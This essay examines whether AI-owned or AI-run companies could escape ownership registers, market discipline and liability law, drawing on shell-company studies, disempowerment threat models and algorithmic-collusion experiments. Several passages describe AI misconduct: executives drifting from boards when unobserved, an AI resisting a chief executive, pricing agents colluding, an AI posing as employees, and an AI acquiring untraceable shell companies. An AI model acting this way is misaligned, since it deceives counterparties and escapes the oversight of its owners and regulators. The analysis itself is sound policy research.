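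Vitali and colleagues also tested two models that leave minority shareholders some control and found similar concentration, which answers part of the objection. However, *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of such measures, finds that each uses its own idea of power and that the field has no common framework for comparing them. The figure of 737 is therefore best read as a rough count of shareholders who could have a large say if they chose to.

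All these firms were well known and most published accounts, but regulators had no map of the whole network until three researchers in Zurich drew one. An AI that built up stakes through thousands of ordinary companies might avoid attention without much secrecy.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

An AI that wanted secrecy would need untraceable shell companies. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easy these are to buy. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 *corporate service providers*, the firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. In a typical email, "Lennart Andersson" from Sweden said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep the matter confidential. He asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would have to provide.

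International rules required the providers to establish who he was. The researchers counted a reply as compliant only if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, such as a passport. Of the replies, 48% fell short of this standard, and 22% included no request for identification. One provider had replied to an earlier enquiry that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

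Emails from low-risk countries such as Sweden, sent to an international sample that included few American firms, had these results:

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 502 | 44.9% |
| Refused | 124 | 11.1% |
| Asked for certified identification | 211 | 18.9% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 184 | 16.5% |
| Asked for no identification | 97 | 8.7% |

Providers in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. In a separate American sample, 41.5% of the providers who replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later peer-reviewed article by Allred, Findley and colleagues on 1,639 firms, also found that providers in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, complied less often than those in developing countries.

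When some of the consultants mentioned the international rules and the penalties for breaking them, providers were no more likely to comply. When others offered extra money for confidentiality, the share of providers asking for certified identification fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. But the share asking for no identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, so it isn't clear that money made an untraceable company easier to get.

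The researchers repeated the experiment a decade later, and *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. Governments had tightened their rules between them, yet the share of emails that led to an offer requiring no identification rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%. The share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two lists of providers differed, so compliance may not really have declined, but it seems unlikely to have improved.

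The researchers did everything by email, and a language model could now do the same. A provider who didn't check whether Lennart Andersson existed would not have noticed if he had been a program. If 8.4% of approaches succeed, as in the original international sample, it takes about 12 emails on average to get an offer. Sending 35 emails would give a 95% chance of at least one offer, if providers decide independently.

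An offer does not guarantee a working business. The researchers never bought the companies, and some providers might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. A company also needs a bank account, and banks make their own checks. Providers' files can also leak. The Panama Papers, which journalists published in 2016 using 11.5 million files leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, exposed the owners of many thousands of shell companies. A leaked file on an AI's company would at least contain the name of whoever had signed the forms.

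### When there is no human to find

Governments try to see through the layers by looking for a company's *beneficial owner*, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. The American definition, as summarised in Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* (2026), covers any natural person who, directly or indirectly, exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it.

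Splitting up the shares can defeat the 25% test. If five people own 20% each, none of them meets it. The founder of the pyramid also falls below the threshold if an official only multiplies her stakes, which gives 6.8%. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, measures ownership by multiplying stakes but also covers control. Since the founder has a majority at every level, she would count as a beneficial owner.

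An AI can't be a beneficial owner, because the definition covers only human beings. If an AI-owned company is at the top of the ownership chain, an honest search will find no beneficial owner.

The rules do provide for a search that fails, although their authors were thinking of companies with thousands of small shareholders. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body that sets international standards against money laundering, tells banks to proceed in three steps:

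1. Look for a human with a controlling ownership interest.
2. If there is none, or if there is doubt about whether that person is really in control, look for a human who controls the company by other means.
3. If there is still nobody, identify the human who holds the position of *senior managing official*, such as the chief executive.

Current EU law also treats the senior manager as the beneficial owner when a company can't find one. Under the new regulation, the company will instead have to declare that it found no beneficial owner, give its reasons and name its senior managers separately. An official who read the declaration would at least know that the manager wasn't the owner, and could ask who had appointed him.

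A bank that can't complete these steps is supposed to refuse the account, so an AI-owned company would need to hire a human manager to carry out the software's decisions. The bank would record the manager's name correctly, and its file on the company would look much like the one for a large listed company with no dominant shareholder.

The second step could catch this arrangement because it concerns control rather than job titles. A bank employee who asked the manager how he made decisions might learn that he didn't make any. But she would be looking for another human who controlled the company, and if he truthfully said there wasn't one, she could go on to the third step and write down his name. A simple change would be to require banks to record whether software has the final say and which company operates it. That would still leave the problem of tracing the AI's actions to a person who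 can be held liable.

### Registers in America, Europe and Britain

In 2021 the United States Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Little of the Act remains in effect, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. After a series of lawsuits, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025 and exempted them later that month, which left about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule.

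In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent. At the same time, FinCEN announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, but not their American ones.

Bayern's memberless LLC would be an American company, so it would not have to report its owners to the federal government. Its founder could withdraw without the government learning that the company no longer had an owner. A bank would still ask about beneficial owners when the company opened an account. FinCEN has kept that requirement for now but acknowledges that the law obliges it to revise the rule.

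The exemption may not last. On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn it and to stop the deletion, according to The National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). They argue that Congress never authorised the Treasury to exempt more than 99.9% of the companies covered by the law. They also argue that a foreign company can avoid the remaining duty by setting up an American subsidiary, according to Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026). This would also be an easy way for an AI-owned company abroad to add a layer of ownership. In November, county attorneys from Arizona and Minnesota told a federal court in Washington that the exemption was plainly illegal, according to Pinner's *Corporate Transparency Unwind Is Illegal, County Attys Say* (2026).

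The Act itself is still in force. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, and the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) points out that a future administration could bring the reporting duty back without a new law. If the data deletion goes ahead first, that administration would have to collect most of the data again.

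The European Union has kept its registers of beneficial owners but no longer guarantees the public access to them. A 2018 directive required that access. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck the provision down because it interfered too seriously with the owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, took their registers offline within days.

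A 2024 directive restores part of the access by letting authorities, banks and anyone with a *legitimate interest* in preventing money laundering consult the registers. It presumes that journalists and campaign groups who work on the subject have such an interest. The packer, who only wants to know who she works for, would probably not qualify. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law.

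Since 2016, Britain has had a free public register of "people with significant control" of companies, such as anyone with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes. For years nobody checked the entries. Findley and colleagues found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX. A company can also state on the register that it has no such person, which would be true if an AI owned it.

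Since March 2024, Britain's company registrar has been able to question and reject suspicious entries. In November 2025, identity checks became compulsory for new directors and people with significant control, and existing ones have to complete them over the following year. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. An invented person would now fail the check, but a retired bus driver in Hull who agreed to be a director for £50 a month would pass, because the check confirms his identity and not whether he makes any decisions.

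## Would competition and customers keep such companies in check?

A shopper can stop buying from a company without knowing who owns it, so markets might restrain AI-owned companies even when banks and public registers can't identify an owner. Competition would probably keep such companies efficient. But companies compete to serve whoever has money to spend, and in an AI-owned economy people might have little of it.

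### Who can punish a company

Suppose the packer's employer cuts wages and starts to ship broken goods. Five groups could make it regret this, but each needs something in order to act:

| Response | What it requires | If AI-controlled companies do most of the buying, lending and investing |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave | Money, another seller, and knowledge of what went wrong | People keep this power only in markets where they are still most of the buyers |
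| Workers quit | Savings or a better job elsewhere | Weak if other employers pay as little or belong to the same chain |
| Lenders refuse | Reliable accounts, and a borrower that needs the loan | Lenders still avoid bad debts, but low wages may make a borrower safer |
| Investors sell | Shares, and a buyer for them | Doesn't apply to a company without shareholders |
| Rivals undercut | Similar technology, and customers who will switch | Still keeps costs down, unless rivals learn to keep prices high |

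AI-controlled companies could be very strict customers. A robot factory that received cracked bearings would presumably change supplier the same day. But if the supplier underpaid its packers or poisoned a river, the factory would have no commercial reason to switch unless the bearings were affected. Most human shoppers ignore such things too, but companies worry about the ones who don't.

Companies would have less reason to fear boycotts if households accounted for a smaller share of spending. In the United States, household spending is nearly 70% of *final demand*, which counts the things buyers use themselves, such as cars and new factories, and leaves out ingredients such as the steel in a car. Suppose AI-controlled companies spent so much on factories and data centres that this share fell to 10%. If half of all households boycotted a company whose sales were divided among buyers in the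 same proportions as final demand, it would lose 5% of its sales, compared with 35% today. Many companies could survive a 5% loss but not a 35% one.

Steelmakers already sell almost nothing to households, but they still depend on them because car makers buy steel to make cars that people want. Steelmakers would stop depending on households only if the steel went into robots that built more mines and steelworks, as in Scott Alexander's closed loop. A grocer would still sell only to people, who could still ruin it by shopping elsewhere, but there would be fewer grocers relative to everything else.

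A smaller share of total demand doesn't have to make people poorer. If total demand grew tenfold while their share fell from 70% to 10%, their spending would rise by 43%. If total demand only doubled, their spending would fall by 71%. Total demand would have to grow sevenfold for their spending to stay the same.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that an economy could stop serving people even if no human or AI set out to seize power. Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they also need people to spend those wages as customers. The authors think this dependence is much of what keeps the economy useful to people.

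AI makes companies less dependent on people. A company that keeps people on its payroll, or makes its software wait for a manager's approval, loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink relative to other income, companies earn less from selling to people and more from selling to one another. AI systems also take over decisions about what to buy, so even people's own spending may reflect their wishes less closely.

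The paper calls the milder outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people have a shrinking share of economic power but may still be well off. This matches the example in which human spending rises by 43%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't secure basic needs. This could happen even if they had more money than today, because AI-controlled companies might bid up the price of land, energy and water faster than people's incomes grew.

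*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, adds that governments may listen less to citizens whose labour they don't need, and that AI could make it harder for people to organise. The authors admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and they think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

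Competition explains the first half of this argument well, that companies would replace workers with AI. A company that can replace a $40,000 worker with $4,000 of computing has an obvious reason to do it, and its rivals soon have to follow. The $36,000 it saves goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, so if the owners are human, people as a group still have the money. They may spend less of it, because the rich save more than workers do, but they own whatever their savings buy. People as a group would lose out only if something besides competition kept the profits from them.

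The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI had stopped improving at the level of the AI manager that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, companies would still have needed staff.

### The production web

Andrew Critch told a more detailed story about competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, several technology firms sell software that helps managers run their companies. The software soon does nearly all the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and other companies use robots to build almost anything. Critch calls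 this network the *production web*. Its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

The companies sell people very cheap goods, so few complain. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air, none of which machines need.

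In another version of Critch's story, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves, regulators demand more reports, and the companies move to countries that demand fewer. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce faster and more cheaply remains. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting one company would achieve little because another would take its place.

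The story depends on much more than competition, though. Companies can use up drinking water only if nobody makes them pay for it. Economists call a cost that a company imposes on others without paying for it an *externality*. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that protects the river has higher costs than one that doesn't. Critch suggests that courts would struggle to help because antitrust law looks at harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods. But pollution law would also have to fail everywhere that mattered, since selling cheap goods is no defence to poisoning a well.

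It is also unclear why the companies would pursue production for its own sake. In the discussion of the post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Critch what had happened to the shareholders, since a company whose AI worked faithfully for them could automate and trade just as fast and then pay dividends. Critch answered that boards would tell their AI chief executives to check in less often, because meetings slowed the company down. Each board would want the others to stop doing this, but stopping alone would put its own company at a disadvantage. Christiano replied that an AI executive that drifts from what its board wants whenever nobody is looking is simply badly aligned.

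They disagree mainly about the cost of supervision. If human review costs 1% of sales and a company would otherwise make a 1% profit on sales, as in Goldstein and Salib's competitive AI market, a company that keeps the review makes no profit, while rivals that drop it keep their 1%. If every company has to keep it, prices rise by about 1% and no company loses business to a rival. So competition could eliminate even a fairly cheap safeguard unless a common rule required it. As Critch says, the failure in his story is a failure to agree on such a rule.

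Christiano also doubted that companies whose only purpose is growth would gain much from their single-mindedness. He estimated that someone who saved 95% of her income while everyone else saved 99% would lose about half her share of wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, about 31%. This is reassuring for billionaires, who can live very well on 5% of their income, but not for the packer, who spends nearly all of hers.

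### When machines can do without people

A year before Critch described the production web, he and David Krueger, a later co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, listed "economic displacement of humans" among the risks in their research agenda, ARCHES. They defined it as a situation in which most people have no bargaining power left to secure humanity's continued survival.

Critch and Krueger's example starts with idealists who set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more transparent. Others follow in manufacturing, then in mining, oil drilling and forestry. Critch and Krueger don't think displacement alone would threaten human survival, even if machines did most of the trading and consuming. The danger begins when some combination of these corporations can maintain and expand itself without people. At that point people can't influence the corporations by refusing to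 work for them or buy from them.

Next, a large machine economy could push temperatures and air quality outside the narrow range in which people can live. This would be another harmful side effect that prices don't reflect. Critch and Krueger write that the leading corporations would have to coordinate to leave people something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce. That coordination would have to succeed among corporations that gain nothing from it, although coordination among human boards fails in the production web.

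No current company is close to this point. An AI-run data centre needs chips from factories with thousands of staff, and those factories need chemicals, lorries and spare parts from thousands of other firms. A strike at any of them would still hurt the data centre's owner. But trade leverage can weaken before every human is dispensable. The engineers who repair chip-making machines could keep their leverage long after the packer had lost hers.

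### Would people lose the profits?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes automation from ownership. He argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income comes from capital, which people own and can have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, developers could keep making copies until the pay barely covered the cost of computing.

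He also sees no reason for competition to give AI systems property of their own. An owner can compete by letting her AI make money unsupervised, and still keep the money. This is a strong objection to the claim that market forces alone would produce an AI-owned economy. They could produce an AI-run one, but it would become AI-owned only if somebody set up ownerless companies like Bayern's or left existing companies without effective owners.

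Davidson expects extreme inequality, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. But he thinks the few people at the top would keep control unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning the systems pursued something other than what those people wanted. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

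Kulveit made three replies. The first is Millidge's point that investors can't easily buy into everything that grows. The second is that property rights depend on states to enforce them. The third is that people may own income in name without having any say in how it is used. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once decided how to spend much of the money that officials collected for them, but the king now has almost no say in how it is spent.

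Davidson asked why property rights would matter more than they already do. A defender of the paper answered that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That is probably the best reply in the exchange. It shows that losing property would be much more dangerous without wages, though not that people would lose it.

The comparison with the king is weaker. As another commenter pointed out, English kings noticed when they were losing their powers. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed. People with large fortunes might fight too, but someone with $3,000 in an index fund has less to fight for and may never read the fund's reports.

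Kulveit and the critics also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit expects a company's AI to serve the company, and he thinks the person in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it. An AI that protected a company's growth could therefore resist a chief executive who wanted to slow that growth. Davidson asks why the chief executive wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's instructions. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that some leaders might let the AI take over eventually in exchange for a century of wealth first.

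Davidson tries to improve the argument by relying more on culture than on competition. He imagines people coming to believe that AI systems deserve to spend some resources as they please, even on things people consider worthless, and the companies that sell AI having little reason to disagree. People would then voluntarily give up part of their property. He finds this more convincing than he had expected, but still less worrying than AI that seeks power.

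### Rival AIs, trade and prices

AI-controlled companies would not necessarily act together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that many such companies would want to protect the legal order that lets them trade, and would help stop any company that turned against it. For example, a shipping line run by one AI system would have good reason to oppose another line that seized cargo.

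Competition between these companies would make it harder for a single AI to take over. It would help the packer less, because two companies can compete fiercely to supply a data centre without caring whether she can afford the rent. They would defend her property rights if the same courts and rules protected theirs. But if they could still enforce contracts with each other after her rights were weakened, competition would give them no reason to object.

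Trade might protect her if the companies still gained something from it. Ricardo's argument implies that they could, since even a slow packer can free a robot for other work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that the gains from trade with people fall to zero as AI stops depending on them. In its model, trade is enough to protect people only while

*dependence* + *cost of conflict* > *share people need*

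Suppose people need 8% of all resources, and an AI would lose 6% without their work and another 5% in taking their share by force. It would lose 11% to gain 8%, so it would do better to keep trading with them. If it no longer needed their work, it would lose only 5% and so gain by taking their share. The paper offers a biological precedent. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that moved into other cells well over a billion years ago. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the job it still needed them for.

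An AI that didn't need people might leave them alone, particularly in an economy so large that their needs were tiny by comparison. The paper's answer is that people need land, food and energy, and an AI might have uses for all of these. In an AI-owned economy, it could outbid people for them without using force. This is a danger for people who rent, but those who own land could refuse to sell as long as the law protected their title.

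Prices would still carry information, which was Hayek's argument for markets. In his 1945 essay's example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without having to know why. AI-controlled companies could respond to such signals faster than people do, and they would learn from the high price of farmland that food was scarce.

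Prices reflect what buyers can pay, not how badly they need something. If a data centre is worth $50,000 an acre to its builder and local people can afford only $20,000 an acre for the food the land grows, the data centre is the more valuable use at market prices, however much people need the food. Prices also leave out harm to a river that nobody owns.

### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

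People benefit from competition between sellers only if the sellers undercut one another. *Algorithmic collusion* is when pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates the idea to about 2015, but the main experiment came later.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had two simple programs sell similar products in a simulated market. In each round, each program chose among 15 prices and could see the prices from the previous round. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps updating an estimate of each choice's long-run profit, usually picks the one with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. Each unit cost $1 to make. Competing normally, the two sellers would have charged about $1.47, and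 a monopolist that owned both would have charged about $1.92.

The programs typically gained 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. They had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and the programs gained only 64% of the cartel's extra profit with three sellers and 56% with four.

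Language models need less practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put two agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they claim to be the first to test language models for this kind of collusion. Each agent saw recent prices and sales and could write notes to itself. The researchers told some agents not to do anything that undermined profitability, and reminded others that a lower price usually sells more. Both groups charged more than the competitive price, and the agents with the profitability instruction charged the most. A shopkeeper could write either instruction without intending to fix prices.

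Language-model sellers can also divide up a market. Ryan Lin and colleagues (2024) gave agents several products to sell and let them choose how much of each to supply. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), which repeated the experiment, agents with a lasting memory came to specialise in different products without contacting one another. *Institutional AI* also tested remedies, running each 90 times. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without safeguards. Written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference, but a system that watched the agents and penalised them reduced severe collusion to 5.6% of runs.

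AI shopping assistants may not solve the problem for customers. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which sellers and an online platform independently learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, which left the customers worse off.

Collusion has also turned out to be rather fragile. Two sellers who each make $100 a month at a high price might face this choice: one of them can undercut the other and make $180 this month, but the other will retaliate and they will both make $50 a month from then on. Keeping the price high pays only if

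100/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 180 + 50*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

where *δ* is what a dollar next month is worth to the seller today. The answer is about 62 cents or more. A less patient seller takes the $180.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested price collusion between agents that ran on open-source language models. Identical agents charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10% when one agent was less patient than the other, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. Adding sellers also broke up the collusion, as did mixing language models with Q-learning programs. Pairing models of different sizes did not break it up, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's lead.

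These results suggest that collusion could be either easier or harder in an AI-owned economy. A company with no household to support can wait a long time for profits, which makes collusion easier. Many companies might also rent the same few models and so behave alike. But if every market had thousands of companies, as there are thousands of warehouses today, they would find it much harder to keep prices up.

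Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations with a handful of sellers. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from about 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This is consistent with the programs having learned to avoid price wars, although the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

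### Why counterparties won't check

Customers and suppliers could avoid a badly behaved AI-controlled company if they knew which company they were dealing with. Arbel and colleagues expect some of them to demand proof, especially before they lend money or sign a long contract. Their proposed A-corp, a company that AI systems run and identified humans own, would make such proof easy to provide. But they give four reasons why private checks would not be sufficient:

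- **Accidents between strangers.** A pedestrian doesn't choose which company's driverless van hits her, so she has no chance to check it beforehand.
- **Deception.** An AI agent can present false credentials or claim to act for a company that has never heard of it. The AI manager of the Stockholm café has already sent city regulators emails in its employees' names.
- **Complicity.** A money launderer doesn't want to know who is on the other side of the deal, and doesn't want the other side to know about him.
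- **Wilful blindness.** An honest supplier may prefer not to ask, because checks cost money, delay the sale and might lose the customer. If something goes wrong later, he can say that he didn't know.

Wilful blindness may be the most common of these. Some of the company-formation firms in *Global Shell Games* asked for no identification. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should eventually require AI agents to present credentials when they do business with the public, and require businesses that deal with them to check those credentials. A business that failed to check might then share liability for any harm.

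## Who can be held liable when an AI-run company does harm?

Suppose the AI manager at the packer's warehouse emails her supervisor a new rule. From tonight, workers must clear jams without stopping the conveyor, which saves four minutes each time. He reads it out at the start of the shift. Three hours later the belt crushes the packer's hand, and a crate falls off it and breaks the back of a lorry driver waiting to load.

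The packer and the driver can't sue the AI, because tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, treats it as an object, as Alexander and colleagues explain. They could instead try to sue the staffing firm, the companies above it, the person who set the AI up, the firm that operates it or the developer of the underlying model. Each claim's chances depend partly on where the warehouse is.

### The staffing firm

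A packer injured at an AI-run company can be compensated without proving that anyone did anything wrong. Nearly every American state requires employers to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for an injured worker's treatment and usually about two-thirds of her lost wages. In return, she generally can't sue her employer. She gets nothing for pain, so she will probably receive much less than a jury would have awarded. But the insurer pays even if the firm has almost no money, regardless of who owns the firm or whether a program gave the order that led to the injury.

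The driver works for a haulage company, so he can sue the staffing firm. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The supervisor is an employee, unlike the AI, and a court would probably find that he was negligent (failed to take reasonable care) when he read out such a dangerous rule. The firm would then have to pay for his negligence.

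If the AI had sent the rule straight to the packers' headsets, the driver would have a harder case. He would need to show that the firm itself was negligent, for instance by letting software change safety rules without anyone checking the changes.

The firm could not easily escape liability by blaming the software. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to disagree with it. Since January 2026,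 a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The driver must still prove negligence. This is easy when the order is to reach into a moving conveyor. It is harder if the AI set the belt's speed from ten thousand sensor readings and the speed was slightly too high for one badly packed crate, because nobody may be able to say what the mistake was or who made it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI's complexity can make the facts so unclear that an injured person can't meet the burden of proof. Courts could avoid this with *strict liability*, which makes a defendant pay without proof of fault, but tort law hasn't adopted it in most areas.

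### The companies above it

Suppose the driver wins $5 million, but the staffing firm has only $100,000 and no liability insurance. He would collect 2% of the award. His lawyer would then ask the court for *veil piercing*, which sets limited liability aside and makes the firm's owners pay.

New York's highest court considered this in 1966, in a case about a taxi fleet. A cab had injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky, who sued William Carlton, one of the main shareholders. Carlton had split the fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. Judge Kenneth Keating's dissent in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* describes how little Walkovszky could collect. Each cab had only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The companies owned nothing but their cabs, which were apparently mortgaged, and their income was "continually drained out". Even the medallions, the valuable city licences to operate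 a taxi, could not be seized to satisfy a court judgment.

The majority nevertheless held that Carlton did not have to pay merely because his companies had too little money. Keating would have held him liable because the companies could not cover claims that were certain to arise from running taxis day and night. He would have applied this rule only to shareholders who take part in the business, and not to those whose companies ran into financial trouble or could not afford more insurance.

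Others had used the arrangement before Carlton. *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), an earlier New York case, concerned a family with 150 taxi companies. Each had two cabs worth $2,300 apiece and a bond that would pay up to $5,000 to one injured person.

Walkovszky then amended his complaint to say that Carlton and the others were running the fleet as individuals, and in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968) a New York appeals court let that claim proceed. One judge objected that the new allegations were vague and that shareholders may lawfully use companies to protect themselves.

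The 1966 majority distinguished two ways to recover damages when a company has no money. According to Lexplug's *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a summary for law students, one is *enterprise liability*, which treats the company as a fragment of a larger business and makes the rest of that business pay. The other makes the human shareholder pay personally. Enterprise liability is more promising for the lorry driver. If one AI runs the whole chain, moves money between its companies and signs for all of them, he can argue, without having to find a human owner, that they are a single business.

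So an ownerless company at the top of the chain wouldn't automatically defeat his claim. If he could pierce the corporate veil of each company below it, he could collect whatever the top company had. But he couldn't go any further, and no human being would risk losing personal assets, such as a house, because of what the companies did.

The driver might also never get that far. He would have to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil at each layer, unless a judge accepted that the whole group was one business. A 1991 study by the law professor Robert Thompson of about 1,600 American veil-piercing cases found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. The companies abroad could argue that an American court had no power over them, and even if the driver won, he might have to ask foreign courts to enforce the judgment.

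### When a company has too little to lose

A company is *judgment-proof* if it has too little money within a court's reach to pay the damages it owes. This is unfair to the victim, and it also makes accidents more likely, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). An injurer with $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one, because either would take everything it has.

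To see how large this effect can be, suppose the warehouse has a 2% chance each year of an accident that does $5 million of harm if there is no safety check. For $40,000 a year, the firm could have a safety engineer review every new rule, which would reduce the chance to 0.5%. The average harm would fall from $100,000 a year to $25,000. Society would avoid $75,000 of harm a year at a cost of $40,000, so the firm ought to hire the engineer.

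But the staffing firm can lose only its $100,000. Without the engineer, it can expect to pay $2,000 a year, which is 2% of that amount. Under strict liability, hiring the engineer would reduce this to $500, so a profit-seeking manager, human or AI, would not spend $40,000 on the engineer to save $1,500.

Shavell found that negligence law suffers somewhat less from this problem. Under strict liability, the firm still pays for any accident that happens despite the engineer. Under negligence, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing, so care saves it more:

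| Firm's assets | What the engineer saves it each year under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $2.2 million | $33,000 | $44,000 |
| $5 million | $75,000 | $100,000 |

A firm with $2.2 million would therefore hire the engineer under negligence law but not under strict liability. Strict liability makes a claim much easier to prove, but it gives a firm of that size less reason to take care than negligence law does. This is a problem for anyone who sees strict liability as the answer to AI accidents.

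A rich group can also limit its losses by dividing its assets among separate companies. Suppose it has ten warehouses and $5 million. If one company holds everything, an accident at any warehouse could cost it the whole $5 million, so it should hire an engineer for each. If the group instead gives each warehouse its own company with $100,000 and keeps the other $4 million in a parent company, an accident would put only $100,000 at risk, and none of the ten has a reason to hire an engineer. Carlton divided a taxi business in much the same way.

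Shavell's model leaves out some reasons that human managers are careful. A manager who bankrupts a firm and seriously injures a lorry driver may lose her job and her reputation, and may feel terrible. An AI that did the same could start again the next day through another company. It might still be careful if its developer had trained it to be, but liability law can encourage that training only by putting pressure on the developer.

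Some AI businesses already resemble the staffing firm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that firms selling AI legal services are often young and short of money, and a bad answer could cost a customer far more than the firm owns. Many customers would also struggle to sue, since they turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Few judgment-proof firms would buy it voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that somebody else would otherwise bear. Sold at cost, full cover for the warehouse without an engineer would be $100,000 a year, of which $98,000 would pay for damages beyond the firm's assets. But if the law required full cover and the insurer could verify that the engineer was checking the rules, the premium would fall to $25,000. The engineer would then save the firm $75,000 a year, well above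 his $40,000.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that judgment-proof firms do behave this way, and others in which compulsory insurance improved matters. But as Shavell pointed out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), compulsory insurance and minimum-capital rules can shut out small firms whose business was worth having. Insurance can even make a firm less careful if the insurer can't see what the firm does. An AI manager might be easier to inspect than a human one, because an insurer could demand its complete logs. But an update to the model could change its behaviour overnight, which would make last year's accident record a poor basis for setting the premium.

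The packer's injury is the best argument for compulsory insurance. She is compensated because the law required someone to insure her before the accident, while the driver has no such protection against the firm.

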